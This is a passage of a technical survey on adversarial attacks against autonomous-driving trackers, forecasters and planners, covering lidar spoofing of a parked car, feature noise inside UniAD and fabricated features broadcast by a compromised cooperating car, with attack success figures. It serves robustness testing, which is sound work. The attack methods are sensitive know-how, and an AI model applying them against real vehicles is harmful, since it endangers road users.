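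The matching threshold involves a similar trade-off. A strict threshold limits how far one false box can pull the track, but the tracker then loses the true box after a smaller displacement. $H$ and $R$ are measured in frames, so a test should also report them in seconds. Sixty frames last two seconds at 30 frames per second and six seconds at 10.

### Four errors and the histories they produce

| Error | What the tracker does | What the forecaster receives |
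|---|---|---|
| Position error | Puts the right car in the wrong place | A complete history with one or more points out of place |
| Velocity error | Stores the wrong speed or direction | A wrong speed input, and recent points that may bend away from the true path |
| Identity switch | Moves a track to another car, or gives the same car a new number | Two cars' movements in one history, or a history that starts again |
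| Lost track | Finds no matching box and eventually deletes the track | Extrapolated points, then nothing |

A constant position error is fairly harmless to a forecast. If every point is half a metre too far right, the speed is still correct and the forecast shifts by about half a metre. But an error that grows from frame to frame looks like motion to the tracker.

Identity switches can be much worse. If a track jumps from our neighbour to a car in the next lane, 3.7 metres away, a history with two states per second will contain a sideways speed of 7.4 metres per second, which no car in normal traffic reaches.

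Published attack scores often don't separate these errors. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) points out that tracker hijacking and identity switching have different goals but share one metric, which counts an attack as successful if the target has a new identity number afterward. It doesn't measure whether the old track still exists and is drifting into the ego vehicle's lane. A tester who cares about forecasts should record the old track's velocity, how long it survives, and how long the real car goes without a track.

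### What ordinary tracking errors cost

Trackers make all four errors without any attacker, and several studies have measured the damage. In *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), random identity switches began to harm two forecasters that used tracks when the chance of a switch reached about 0.8% per track, and the harm was significant above 1%. One of the two also took an image as input and was harmed less, presumably because the image doesn't depend on the tracker.

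*Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) gives an example of such a switch. Two pedestrians meet and separate, the tracker confuses them, and the forecast for one of them suddenly differs sharply from those made moments earlier. The forecaster also needed at least four past positions, so some newly found pedestrians had no forecast.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiMAP*, tested the extreme case in which every agent loses its identity. They took QCNet, a strong forecaster, and ran it on Argoverse 2, a public forecasting dataset with ten states per second. Then they removed the track identities from its input, which left it unable to link past detections to the current car. Their own model, HiMAP, is a fallback that reconstructs an agent's past from unlabelled detections on the map:

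| Model and input | minADE, best of six (m) | Miss rate | Final error, one forecast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet with correct tracks | 0.65 | 16% | 4.30 |
| QCNet without identities | 2.00 | 52% | 11.59 |
| QCNet without identities, retrained for this | 0.77 | 21% | 5.16 |
| HiMAP, without identities | 0.68 | 17% | 4.61 |

Retraining recovered about nine tenths of the loss, so most of the damage came from a kind of input absent from QCNet's training data rather than from the missing history itself. The same may be true of attacks that break tracks, which a tester can check by retraining the forecaster on broken tracks and repeating the attack.

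Xu and colleagues also found that QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of a new track's history before it was more accurate than HiMAP. In that time, the average vehicle travelled 10.7 metres. After a hijack, this delay comes on top of the frames the tracker needs to create a new track.

Smaller tracking errors also accumulate and make forecasts less accurate. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* (Weng et al., 2022) attributes the loss of accuracy on real tracker output to noisy tracks, fragments and identity switches. Its forecaster uses detections and affinities (scores for how likely two detections are to be the same object) instead of finished tracks. In scenes with tracking errors, this cut the forecast error by up to 88.6%.

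Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, studied pedestrian forecasters on real tracker output. They point out that tracking errors tend to persist from one frame to the next because filters have inertia. They model the error $n_t$ as

$$n_{t+1} = (1-\theta\,\Delta t)\,n_t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise, $\sigma$ sets its size and $\theta$ determines how fast old errors fade. They use $\theta = 0.15$, so if $\Delta t$ is one frame, 85% of an error carries over to the next frame.

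On street-surveillance footage from Oxford, the forecaster VISTA had an average error of 1.57 metres for the best of 20 forecasts when trained only on clean tracks. Training with independent noise reduced this to 0.92 metres, and training with persistent noise to 0.64. For another forecaster, MART, whether the noise was persistent hardly mattered (0.60 against 0.58 metres). Filtering the tracker's output again greatly reduced VISTA's error but reduced MART's only from 0.81 to 0.76 metres.

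VISTA was also overconfident. The areas that should have contained the true position 95% of the time did so only 26% of the time. A planner that uses these areas to keep a safe distance would leave too little room.

Real tracking errors make a track drift, whereas independent noise at each frame makes it jitter. A test of whether an attack is worse than ordinary tracking error should therefore include, as a control, random errors that last for several frames, preferably matching the size and persistence of errors measured on the tracker under test.

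### From lidar points to a wrong forecast

Two studies follow an attack through the detector and tracker to the forecast and the plan. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers an ego vehicle passing a parked car. The attacker places objects near the parked car, which add lidar points that distort its apparent shape, so the detector's box is slightly wrong. To choose the positions, the attacker searches for box errors that make the forecaster predict that the parked car will pull out, then for object positions that produce those errors.

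Lou and colleagues used PGD to change one of the history's five states at a time to find which had the most effect. They measured the average distance between the parked car's forecast and the ego vehicle's planned path. Changing the latest state reduced this distance from 6.3 to 2.7 metres for the forecaster Trajectron++ and from 6.3 to 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Changing the oldest state reduced AgentFormer's distance only to 5.9 metres. The researchers explain that Trajectron++ reads the states in order and relies heavily on the last one, while models like AgentFormer measure all positions relative to the latest frame, so an error there shifts everything else. They call the attack single-point because of this sensitivity to the latest state.

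The box's position was mostly accurate to within 1 metre, but its heading sometimes flipped by almost half a turn. A parked car's position history contains no motion to contradict the false heading, so a forecaster that takes heading as an input may be especially easy to mislead.

The tests used 100 nuScenes scenes at four simulated speeds, with the detector PIXOR, the CenterPoint tracker, Trajectron++ and a conventional planner. With up to 2,000 queries to the driving system, the attack reached a "collision rate" of 63%, meaning the share of cases in which the parked car's forecast overlapped the ego vehicle's planned path. No physical collisions occurred. The attack changed the plan by 2.2 metres on average. When the attacker prepared the attack on Trajectron++ but the ego vehicle used AgentFormer, the rate was at most 31%.

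Lou and colleagues also drove a test car past a parked one at about 5 and 10 kilometres per hour and fed the recordings to the driving system. The plan changed by more than 1 metre in 18 of 20 runs, compared with none of 10 when they placed the objects at random. This is good evidence that the effect persists despite real lidar noise, though they tested it only at very low speeds and with full knowledge of the models.

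A single wrong state soon loses its influence, because each new frame pushes it further back in the history. Yu, Han and colleagues, in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, therefore extended the attack to five consecutive frames. They treat each frame in turn as the latest one, compute the most harmful box error for it, and then search for object positions that produce the whole sequence. They compared this with the single-point attack on 50 nuScenes scenes, using the same four models as Lou and colleagues:

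| Test | Single-point attack | Multi-frame attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate at the chosen moment | 42% | 64% |
| Average collision rate over four time steps | 26% | 53% |
| Average change to the plan at the chosen moment | 1.2 m | 2.4 m |
| Collision rate when the ego vehicle is 1 m from the expected point | 12% | 62% |
| Collision rate on AgentFormer, without access to it | 28% | 26% |

The multi-frame attack's advantage at the chosen moment is uncertain because the sample is small and the results vary considerably with the settings. It produced overlaps in 32 of 50 scenes, against 21 for the single-point attack. Its rate ranged from 44% to 68% depending on a setting of the search algorithm, and with the smallest objects the single-point attack did better, at 50% against 40%. The multi-frame attack's advantage is clearer in how long it lasts and how well it tolerates a change in the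 ego vehicle's position. On AgentFormer, it had no advantage in collision rate.

For a tester, how long the forecast error lasts probably matters more than its peak. A planner that produces a new path several times a second can recover from one bad forecast, but it is less likely to recover if the forecasts stay wrong for several steps.

### Trackers that learn their own state

Query-based trackers such as the one in UniAD have no Kalman filter or velocity gain, so the arithmetic of the worked example doesn't apply to them. In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such trackers on videos of pedestrians.

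They developed two attacks on the camera images. Flooding creates persistent false tracks, which use up the limited number of queries and push out real ones. Memory corruption makes an object's vector as different as possible from its vector in the previous frame, so the tracker can't connect the two. Each perturbation lasted one frame and changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. The table gives HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines detection and identity, for two of the trackers on MOT20, a set of videos of dense crowds:

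| Attack | Main target | MOTRv2 | MeMOTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 59.6 | 69.6 |
| Hijacking | Kalman filter's prediction | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| F&F | Kalman filter's prediction | 58.9 | 44.5 |
| Daedalus | Detector, with many false boxes | 29.3 | 62.5 |
| Flooding | Number of queries | 29.6 | 57.7 |
| Memory corruption | Learned state | 56.7 | 37.7 |

Attacks designed for older trackers can still harm query-based ones. F&F took 25 points off MeMOTR's score, and Daedalus did slightly more damage to MOTRv2 than flooding did. Bouzidi and colleagues conclude that such attacks are ineffective on query-based trackers, which is true of the two Kalman attacks on MOTRv2 but not of these. The most harmful attack depends on the tracker, so a test should use several kinds, including simple ones that only add false boxes.

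The damage can also outlast the attack, as it does with a Kalman filter. In one sequence, a single attacked frame made MeMOTR drop all its tracks, and it began new ones only 15 frames later, although the frames in between were clean. In simulated acoustic and electromagnetic attacks on the camera, scores fell by 5 to 19 points across the five trackers. Bouzidi and colleagues didn't test a driving system, so the effect on a forecaster that uses the same vectors is still unknown.

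These vectors also change more just before ordinary identity switches. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) measures how much MeMOTR's track queries change between frames in videos of dancers. The average change was 1.24 while a track was stable and 2.88 just before an identity switch. When a stable moment and a moment before a switch are picked at random, the change is larger before the switch about 84% of the time. Such measurements can help set the noise budget for agent features, but they have to be made separately for each model.

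## Adding noise to agent features and predicted states inside the model

UniAD's tracker passes each nearby car to the forecaster as a vector of 256 numbers. A tester can add noise to that vector without first finding an image or a false box that would produce the same change. The tester can also add noise to the vectors that carry the map, the forecasts and the ego vehicle's intention. An attacker usually can't do this without controlling the ego vehicle's software, except in cooperative driving, where cars send such vectors to each other by radio.

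### The module-wise attack

Wang and colleagues add noise to UniAD at five points: the camera images ($N_I$), the agent features ($N_A$), the map features ($N_M$), the predicted-state features ($N_T$) and the ego vehicle's intention ($N_E$). They don't add noise to the occupancy forecast because UniAD uses it only to correct the finished plan, and no gradient passes through that step.

The attack tries to raise the sum of UniAD's five training losses, minus a penalty on the size of the noise:

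$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{track}}+L_{\text{map}}+L_{\text{motion}}+L_{\text{occ}}+L_{\text{plan}} - \sum_i \sigma_i \lVert N_i\rVert_2 .$$

Here $L_{\text{motion}}$ is the forecasting loss. The weight $\sigma_i$ is $8\times10^{-6}$ for the images and $2\times10^{-4}$ for the other four noises.

At each point, the attack starts from random noise within the budget. UniAD then runs from images to plan with all five noises in place, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for each of them. All five then take a PGD step at once:

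$$N_i \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\Big(N_i + \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{N_i} L_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big).$$

The attack repeats this $k = 10$ times. Because the updates are synchronised, each noise's update accounts for the damage the others already cause. Each step changes a number by about $0.32\,\epsilon$, so one that starts at $-\epsilon$ can reach $+\epsilon$ in seven steps.

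The penalty has little effect. If the noise on each of an agent's 256 numbers has size $\epsilon$, the noise vector has length $16\,\epsilon$, and the penalty adds a slope of $2\times10^{-4}/16$, or about 0.00001, for each number. Since the update uses only the sign of the total slope, the penalty can reverse a step only where the losses have a smaller slope. It therefore removes noise from numbers that hardly affect the losses and leaves the noise on the rest at the limit.

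So the real restriction is the budget $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues give a limit of 8 for the images, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255, but they give no figure for the agent features, so the noise on those features may have been small or large compared with their normal variation.

Summing the losses can also make the attack help one task while harming another. Suppose that raising one number in an agent feature changes the forecasting loss with a slope of $+3$ and the planning loss with a slope of $-2$. The sum has a slope of $+1$, so the attack raises the number, even though this makes the plan slightly better.

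### What each noise can change

Noise on a car's agent features changes the vector that describes its appearance and past motion. The noise is added after the tracker has finished with the current frame, so the car's box, identity and current position are still correct. If the car is driving straight in the lane to the ego vehicle's left, the forecaster may treat it as if it had begun to change lanes. The error can also spread to the forecasts for other cars and to the ego vehicle's query, because the forecaster lets all of these interact. The occupancy module uses the agent features too.

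Noise on the predicted-state features is added after the forecaster has produced its six futures for the car, so it changes neither the paths nor their probabilities and can't affect minADE. Only the occupancy module receives the altered vector, and it may mark the wrong cells as filled. The planner might then push its draft path away from an empty stretch of road, or fail to push it away from an occupied one.

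| Noise on | Still correct | First output to change | Route to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing for certain | Boxes, tracks and map | Every route, including the bird's-eye-view grid |
| Agent features | Boxes, identities and map | Forecasts and occupancy | Ego vehicle's query and the final correction |
| Map features | Boxes, identities and the map as drawn | Forecasts | Ego vehicle's query and the final correction |
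| Predicted-state features | All of these and the forecasts | Occupancy | The final correction only |
| Ego vehicle's intention | Everything before the planner | The plan | Direct |

The second row can change depending on whether a test adds noise to the stored track query or to a copy. UniAD carries its track queries into the next frame, so noise in the stored query carries over too and may cause the tracker to lose the car. In *RobustE2E*, only image noise lowered the tracking scores, which suggests that its feature noise did not carry over.

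### Why aligned noise is so much stronger than random noise

Suppose a later module computes one quantity, such as how far to the left the car will be in three seconds, as a weighted sum of the 256 numbers in its feature vector. Noise $\delta$ shifts the result by

$$\Delta = \sum_{j=1}^{256} w_j\,\delta_j .$$

Let the weights $w_j$ be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and let no $\delta_j$ exceed $\epsilon$ in size. The worst noise gives every $\delta_j$ the size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight, so that all 256 terms push in the same direction. The average size of a Gaussian weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$, so

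$$\Delta_{\text{worst}} = \epsilon\sum_j |w_j| \approx 256 \times 0.80\,\epsilon \approx 204\,\epsilon .$$

If the noise is instead uniformly random between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$, each $\delta_j$ has a standard deviation of $\epsilon/\sqrt3$. The terms have random signs and mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

$$\Delta_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt3}\times\sqrt{256} \approx 9.2\,\epsilon .$$

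Aligned noise moves the end of the neighbour's forecast about 22 times as far as random noise with the same limit typically does. If random noise typically moves it by 10 centimetres, aligned noise moves it by 2.2 metres, which is more than half a lane. Random noise would almost never move it that far. A stricter control sets every number to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and has a standard deviation of $16\,\epsilon$, so the effect of aligned noise is still about 13 times as large.

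For $n$ numbers, the ratio for uniform noise is $\sqrt{6n/\pi}$. Twenty agents have 5,120 numbers in total, so the ratio would be 99 if the output depended about equally on every number. A camera image has millions of numbers, so the same limit $\epsilon$ can allow far more damage at one point in the model than at another.

Real forecasters aren't linear, but their hidden states do seem to contain directions of this kind. *Words in Motion* (2024) uses pairs of opposites to fit "control vectors" to transformer-based forecasters. In its examples, adding the speed vector to the hidden states raises a car's predicted speed, and subtracting it lowers that speed. The paper uses these vectors to steer forecasters, but an attacker could presumably use gradients to find similar directions without knowing what they mean.

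### What the attack did to UniAD

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with two others that add noise only to the images. The image-specific attack computes new noise for each input, while the image-agnostic attack uses the same noise for every input.

| Score on nuScenes | Clean | Image-agnostic | Image-specific | Module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMOTA | 0.367 | 0.231 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
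| Recall in tracking | 0.449 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Identity switches | 442 | 224 | 325 | 2,706 |
| minADE (m) | 0.733 | 1.119 | 1.424 | 2.985 |
| Miss rate | 16.4% | 22.6% | 26.5% | 40.9% |
| Average L2 error of the plan (m) | 1.09 | 1.31 | 2.90 | 5.37 |
| Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |

The attack raised the planning error to about five times its clean value and the collision rate to more than thirteen times. Wang and colleagues attribute this to error accumulation, since the attack degrades both perception and forecasting, and the plan depends on both.

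The scores in the middle of the table need careful reading because UniAD's forecasting errors count only detected agents. Recall fell by almost 90%, so the minADE of 2.985 metres probably covers only a small fraction of the agents in the clean test.

The identity switches are also hard to interpret. Both image attacks reduced them, most likely because a tracker that finds few objects has few identities to confuse. The module-wise attack had the same recall as the image-specific one but over eight times as many switches. If the noise on the agent features carried over to the next frame, it may be the cause. Otherwise the cause must be the image noise, which the module-wise attack aims partly at the tracking loss, whereas the image attacks were designed for simpler models that turn an image straight into a driving command. The results don't show which explanation is right, so the jump from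 442 to 2,706 is weak evidence about the effect of noise on agent features.

The image attacks also had only one place to add noise, while the module-wise attack had five. *RobustE2E*, by a partly overlapping team, gives a better idea of how much the extra places matter, because it compares the five-point attack with several standard attacks on the images. It uses a limit of 0.2 at every point, with five steps for the iterative attacks:

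| Attack on UniAD | minADE (m) | L2 error of the plan (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 1.08 | 0.00% |
| PGD on images | 1.35 | 2.33 | 1.14% |
| MI-FGSM on images | 1.34 | 2.41 | 1.98% |
| Module-wise, five points | 1.93 | 2.68 | 1.52% |

MI-FGSM is an iterative attack that carries momentum from one gradient step to the next. With these settings, the four internal noises added only about 0.3 metres to the planning error, compared with 2.5 metres in the test by Wang and colleagues. The collision rate was also lower than with MI-FGSM. But on ST-P3, an older and simpler end-to-end model, the noises added 2.1 metres. The two teams' clean scores for UniAD also differ, most obviously in tracking (an AMOTA of 0.576 against 0.367), so they probably used different scenes or settings. The effect of adding internal noise to an image attack evidently depends on the model and the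 budget.

### One interface at a time

*RobustE2E* repeated the test on UniAD with noise at only one point at a time, because the five-point attack can't show which connection is weakest. The noise had one of two aims. "Task-oriented" noise maximises the loss of a neighbouring task, which is tracking for noise in the image, forecasting for noise in agent and map features, occupancy prediction for noise in predicted-state features, and planning for noise in the ego vehicle's intention. "Plan-oriented" noise maximises the planning loss wherever it enters.

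Task-oriented noise raised minADE by 2.32 metres on average, while plan-oriented noise raised it by only 0.19 metres. But plan-oriented noise harmed the plan more, especially when it was added to the images or the agent features.

The comparison between entry points also depended on the score:

- Image noise did more harm to forecasts and occupancy than noise on the agent features did.
- Noise on the agent features did more harm to the plan than image noise did.
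- Noise on the agent features was worse than noise on the map features for forecasts, occupancy and the plan.
- Noise on the predicted-state features lowered the occupancy score but had little effect on the plan's L2 error. Its effect on the collision rate was slightly clearer.

*RobustE2E* concludes that the planner has little ability to recover from failures in earlier modules, and that perception, especially detection and tracking, is the most critical target. Harming one task doesn't necessarily harm the plan, so the full attack uses the sum of all the losses as a balanced objective.

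### Testing that reading

The noise that harmed the plan most barely changed minADE, so the planner may have failed even though the forecasts were nearly right. This could happen because noise on the agent features can reach the plan through the ego vehicle's query (see the table of routes), regardless of its effect on the forecasts for other cars. The claim about recovery assumes instead that the planner receives bad forecasts and fails to correct them.

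A simple calculation shows why noise aimed at the forecast and noise aimed at the plan can have very different effects. Treat the forecast and the plan as two unrelated weighted sums of the same 256 numbers. Noise aligned with the forecast shifts it by about $204\,\epsilon$. For the plan, the same noise is a random pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so it typically shifts the plan by $16\,\epsilon$, about 13 times less. In *RobustE2E*, the effects of the two kinds of noise on minADE differed by a factor of 12. The close match is surely luck, since UniAD isn't linear and the average includes image noise. Still, a gap this large can arise even if the planner isn't unusually bad at recovering.

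Alternatively, the plan-oriented noise may have changed which of the six futures was most probable, which minADE doesn't measure, or moved that future slightly towards the ego vehicle. A tester can separate these explanations by running UniAD with noisy agent features but replacing the ego vehicle's query with a clean copy just before the planner. If the plan recovers, the damage came through that query; otherwise, it likely came through occupancy.

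Later work by members of the same group suggests that the summed loss was a poor choice for testing the plan. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attacked UniAD at all five points with the same limit of 0.2 and the same number of steps, and compared three attacks. Aiming every noise at the plan did the most harm, the summed loss came second, and aiming each noise at its neighbouring task did far less. They report that their defence, which trains the model on such noise, reduced the error under the plan-oriented attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies an error of about 6 metres without the defence. The summed loss in *RobustE2E* gave an error of 2.68 metres, so it may have missed more than half of the damage possible within the same limits.

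The summed loss wasn't the worst case for forecasts either. With noise at five points, it raised minADE by 1.44 metres, while task-oriented noise at a single point raised it by 2.32 metres on average.

The conclusion about perception has better support, but it does not separate detection and tracking errors from weakness in the connection between the tracker and the forecaster. Noise on the agent features leaves the tracker's boxes and identities correct, so the damage it does suggests that this connection is weak but does not prove that detection or tracking errors are especially harmful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues reach a similar view from their training experiments, in which noise at this connection contributed more to robustness than noise at any other single point.

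Noise on the agent features harmed the plan more than noise on the images or map features. The number of values can't explain this, because thirty agents would have only 7,680, while the map features have 76,800 and the images have millions. The shared limit of 0.2 might explain it if agent features normally vary much less than map features. Until someone repeats the comparison with limits scaled to each feature's natural variation, the ranking holds only for this limit.

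Noise in the predicted-state features has a weak effect because these features reach the plan only through the final correction, which blocks the gradient. Plan-oriented noise therefore has no gradient to follow and presumably stays random. Task-oriented noise has a gradient, but following it only makes the occupancy predictions worse. A fair test would need a search that doesn't use gradients, or a differentiable substitute for the correction step. Even then, a large increase in planning error is unlikely, because the correction starts from a clean draft path and tries to stay near it. Collision rate is the better metric here because the correction is designed to avoid collisions.

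*RobustE2E* also shows one scene with noise added at each point in turn. Noise on the ego vehicle's intention changed the plan the most. This doesn't fit well with the claim that attacking perception does the most harm, although one scene is too little evidence to reject that claim.

VAD doesn't have the same kind of separate modules as UniAD, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues added noise to its vectors for detection, mapping, motion and planning. They found VAD more resilient than UniAD, possibly because of its vector-based design. The result probably isn't due to VAD copying the ego vehicle's status, which makes some planners look robust. VAD's error without added noise was 0.73 metres in their test, which matches the version that doesn't receive ego status as input.

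But the attacks may have failed to find the most harmful noise. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues added noise to VAD's images, five steps of PGD raised the planning error to 0.93 metres, less than the 0.96 metres from a single step of FGSM with the same limit. AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks, raised it to 1.35 metres. When more steps do less harm, a tester should suspect a poor search before concluding that the model is robust. Each PGD step was a fifth of the limit, so a noise value that started at $-\epsilon$ could get no further than zero in five steps. The feature attacks used the same limit and number of steps.

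### Cars that send their features to each other

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues object in *AD²* (2026) that studies of noise between modules often assume unrealistic white-box access. This objection is weaker for cooperative perception, in which cars and roadside units broadcast feature maps from their sensors and each car combines these with its own to detect objects it can't see alone. An attacker who owns one participating car can broadcast any features they like. Signing the messages doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has a valid identity.

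In the threat model of *GLST* (2026), a compromised car can add only bounded noise to its own features and can't see the private features of honest cars. It also has to act quickly, since these systems exchange data about ten times a second.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, tested five systems that combine features from different kinds of sensors. Their attacker tries to make real objects disappear. The limit for each number is

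$$|\delta_i| \le \epsilon\cdot\max\big(|f_i|,\ \overline{|f|}\big),$$

where $f_i$ is the ego vehicle's own feature at that place and $\overline{|f|}$ is the average size of its features. This makes $\epsilon$ comparable between models whose features have different scales. But $\epsilon=1$ is a generous budget, because the noise can be as large as the feature itself.

The table shows average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, on simulated driving scenes with $\epsilon=1$. "Uniform-step PGD" uses one step size for all the numbers. "Adaptive PGD" adjusts the step for each number and uses 500 gradients from five starting points. The generator is a neural network that Wang, Liu and colleagues trained in advance to produce the noise in a single pass.

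| System | Clean | Random noise | Uniform-step PGD | Adaptive PGD | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.822 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.727 | 0.136 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.800 | 0.709 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.785 | 0.369 | 0.768 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.299 | 0.062 | 0.128 |

Optimised noise did much more damage than random noise in all five systems, as the weighted-sum calculation suggests. The random control also shows when a noise budget is too large to be informative. At $\epsilon=1.5$, random noise reduced HEAL's score to 0.400 and STAMP's to 0.342. Without the control, results at that budget would look like a dramatic weakness to adversarial noise, although random noise causes much of the damage.

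PGD with a uniform step size was weaker than random noise on HEAL and STAMP. Most of the feature map is empty background with values near zero, so a step based on the average perturbation limit is far too small for the few large values that represent objects. In HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the loss also had a gradient of exactly zero for more than 99% of the values the attacker could change. PGD left those values untouched, and neighbouring cells still detected the object. The generator also spreads its noise over these surrounding cells. Anyone running PGD on UniAD's agent features should check for both problems by scaling the steps to each feature and counting the values with zero gradient.

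The generator took about 2 milliseconds per frame and used no gradients or queries during the attack. A generator trained on HEAL worked almost as well against STAMP as one trained on STAMP itself (0.072 versus 0.063). Generators trained on the other systems had almost no effect on CodeFilling, which replaces each feature with the nearest entry from a fixed list.

False features can do more harm than missing ones. On real recordings, setting the attacker's features to zero changed the score by at most 0.011, while the generator lowered HEAL's score from 0.744 to 0.290 in the test with two lidar sensors. A car that simply combines everyone's features can also become worse at detecting objects its own sensors can see. In simulation, the generator erased objects that only the ego vehicle could see, 39% of them in HEAL and 51% in STAMP.

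Wang, Liu and colleagues measured only detection. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, examined how the detection error affects the forecast. Their attacker moves the neighbouring car's detected position towards the ego vehicle's lane by up to 0.5 metres in each of three frames, rather than erasing the car.

Ordinary feature noise, optimised using PGD with one step per frame, moved the detected box to the intended place in only 9% to 15% of simulated cases, because features from honest cars counteracted the change. A second method succeeded in 75% to 94% of cases. The attacker calculated what a lidar would have recorded if the car were really in the false position, converted this into features, and made them two or three times as strong. A small network then corrected the result. The PGD baseline was weak, so the comparison doesn't prove that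 realistic features are better than well-optimised noise.

The 0.5-metre shifts led to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which typically resulted in an average displacement error of 3 to 5 metres in the forecasts from GRIP++. When the attacker had full access to GRIP++, the attack brought the neighbour's predicted path within 3 metres of the ego vehicle in 25% to 46% of simulated scenes, depending on the perception model. In a closed-loop simulation, the ego vehicle braked for no reason in 9 of 12 runs.

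The attacker prepared the attack on GRIP++, but it also worked when the ego vehicle used Trajectron++, with the predicted path coming within 3 metres in 38% to 50% of simulated scenes. Zhang, Zhang and Mao conclude that a corrupted track produces unsafe forecasts whichever forecaster the car uses. Two forecasters are a small sample for such a general claim, particularly as Trajectron++ is known to rely heavily on a track's latest state.

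Both studies leave out end-to-end driving models. The system in *End-to-End Autonomous Driving through V2X Cooperation* (2024) would be a natural target, because its roadside units send agent queries to the car, the same kind of vector that UniAD's tracker passes to its forecaster. Its reliability test randomly discards some of these queries. Detection and tracking get worse gradually as more are discarded, and with none left they are about as good as with the car's own sensors alone. But the results for HEAL suggest that a false query could do more harm than a missing one. An adversarial version of the test would keep every query and change its contents within a measured limit.

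### Planners without agent features

Some newer planners have no vector for each car, so an attack has to target something else inside the model. *Off the Rails* attacks DiffusionDrive, a planner that scores each path in a fixed set of candidates, by adding noise to the camera images to change those scores. In scenes from NAVSIM, nearly invisible noise makes the planner switch from a safe path in the middle of its lane to another candidate that leads to a collision. A test of such a planner should record the gap between the best score and the highest score of any unsafe path, since a small gap means that little noise is needed to reverse the choice.

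This attack also avoids the access problem, because perturbing an image doesn't require writing to the model's internal vectors. Bouzidi and colleagues criticise an earlier attack on trackers for assuming that the attacker can inject noise into extracted features, and their own memory attack perturbs the image's pixels instead.

The same approach can set a justified limit on noise added directly to UniAD's agent features. A tester can run an image attack with a small pixel limit, record how far each agent's feature vector moves, and cap the direct noise at those distances. If direct noise does much more damage than image noise that moves the vectors equally far, it probably relies on combinations of changes that an attacker can produce only with access to the software.

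## Changing an agent's observed path to mislead the forecast

Adding noise to agent features requires access to the ego vehicle's software, but someone driving the car in the next lane can change that car's observed history by driving differently. In experiments, shifting the positions in that history by a few tens of centimetres often moves the forecast by metres.

### How 20 centimetres become metres

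The simplest useful forecaster takes the speed between the last two positions and assumes that it continues. If positions arrive every $\Delta t$ seconds and the last one moves by $\delta$, the forecast for $T$ seconds ahead moves by

$$\delta\left(1+\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right).$$

If a forecast assumes that a neighbouring car will keep the velocity measured between its last two observed positions, the error from shifting the last position grows over time. At two positions per second, moving that position 0.2 metres to the right creates a false sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second. The forecast is then 1.4 metres off after three seconds and 2.6 metres off after six. At ten positions per second, the same shift would cause an error of 6.2 metres after three seconds, so a forecaster with frequent data needs to use more than the last two positions.

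How far the error grows depends on how the forecaster uses the history. This table compares three simple rules on a history of four positions, half a second apart, with each position free to move by up to 0.2 metres:

| Rule | Error at 3 s, last position moved | Error at 3 s, worst change to all positions |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a straight line through all four positions | 0.5 m | 1.2 m |
| Extend the latest speed | 1.4 m | 2.6 m |
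| Extend the latest speed and acceleration | 5.0 m | 17.0 m |

The third rule works best for a car braking steadily, but it's also the most sensitive to small errors because it calculates acceleration from differences between differences. The straight line is the least sensitive but reacts late when a car actually brakes. A learned forecaster may behave like any of these rules, depending on the scene.

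The worst change is a zigzag. For the second rule, it moves the last position 0.2 metres one way and the previous position 0.2 metres the other way, which requires an acceleration of 2.4 metres per second squared. The motion limits that Zhang, Hu and colleagues took from ApolloScape allow this acceleration along the lane. The sideways limits from all three of their datasets are too low to allow it, at between 0.6 and 1.9 metres per second squared.

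### Searching for the worst path

Their attack can have any of six goals: raising ADE, raising FDE, or pushing the forecast left, right, forwards or backwards. For the four directional goals, it maximises the directional error $D$ described earlier, the average error in the chosen direction. Suppose the neighbour drives straight on, but its forecast drifts another half metre to the right at each of six steps. The sideways errors run from 0.5 to 3.0 metres, so $D$ is 1.75 metres for "right", −1.75 for "left" and zero for the other two directions. With a steady drift like this, an average of 1.85 metres (half a lane) puts the last predicted position more than 3 metres to the side, probably in another lane.

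Shifting a neighbouring car's observed path to the right makes the car seem to cut in. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues describe the opposite attack, in which a car is on a collision course with the ego vehicle but the forecast shows it passing safely.

The white-box version of the attack by Zhang, Hu and colleagues uses PGD:

1. Start with a random shift of each past position.
2. Shrink the shifts until the path satisfies all the limits, including the maximum of 1 metre per position.
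3. Run the forecaster on the shifted path and calculate the chosen error.
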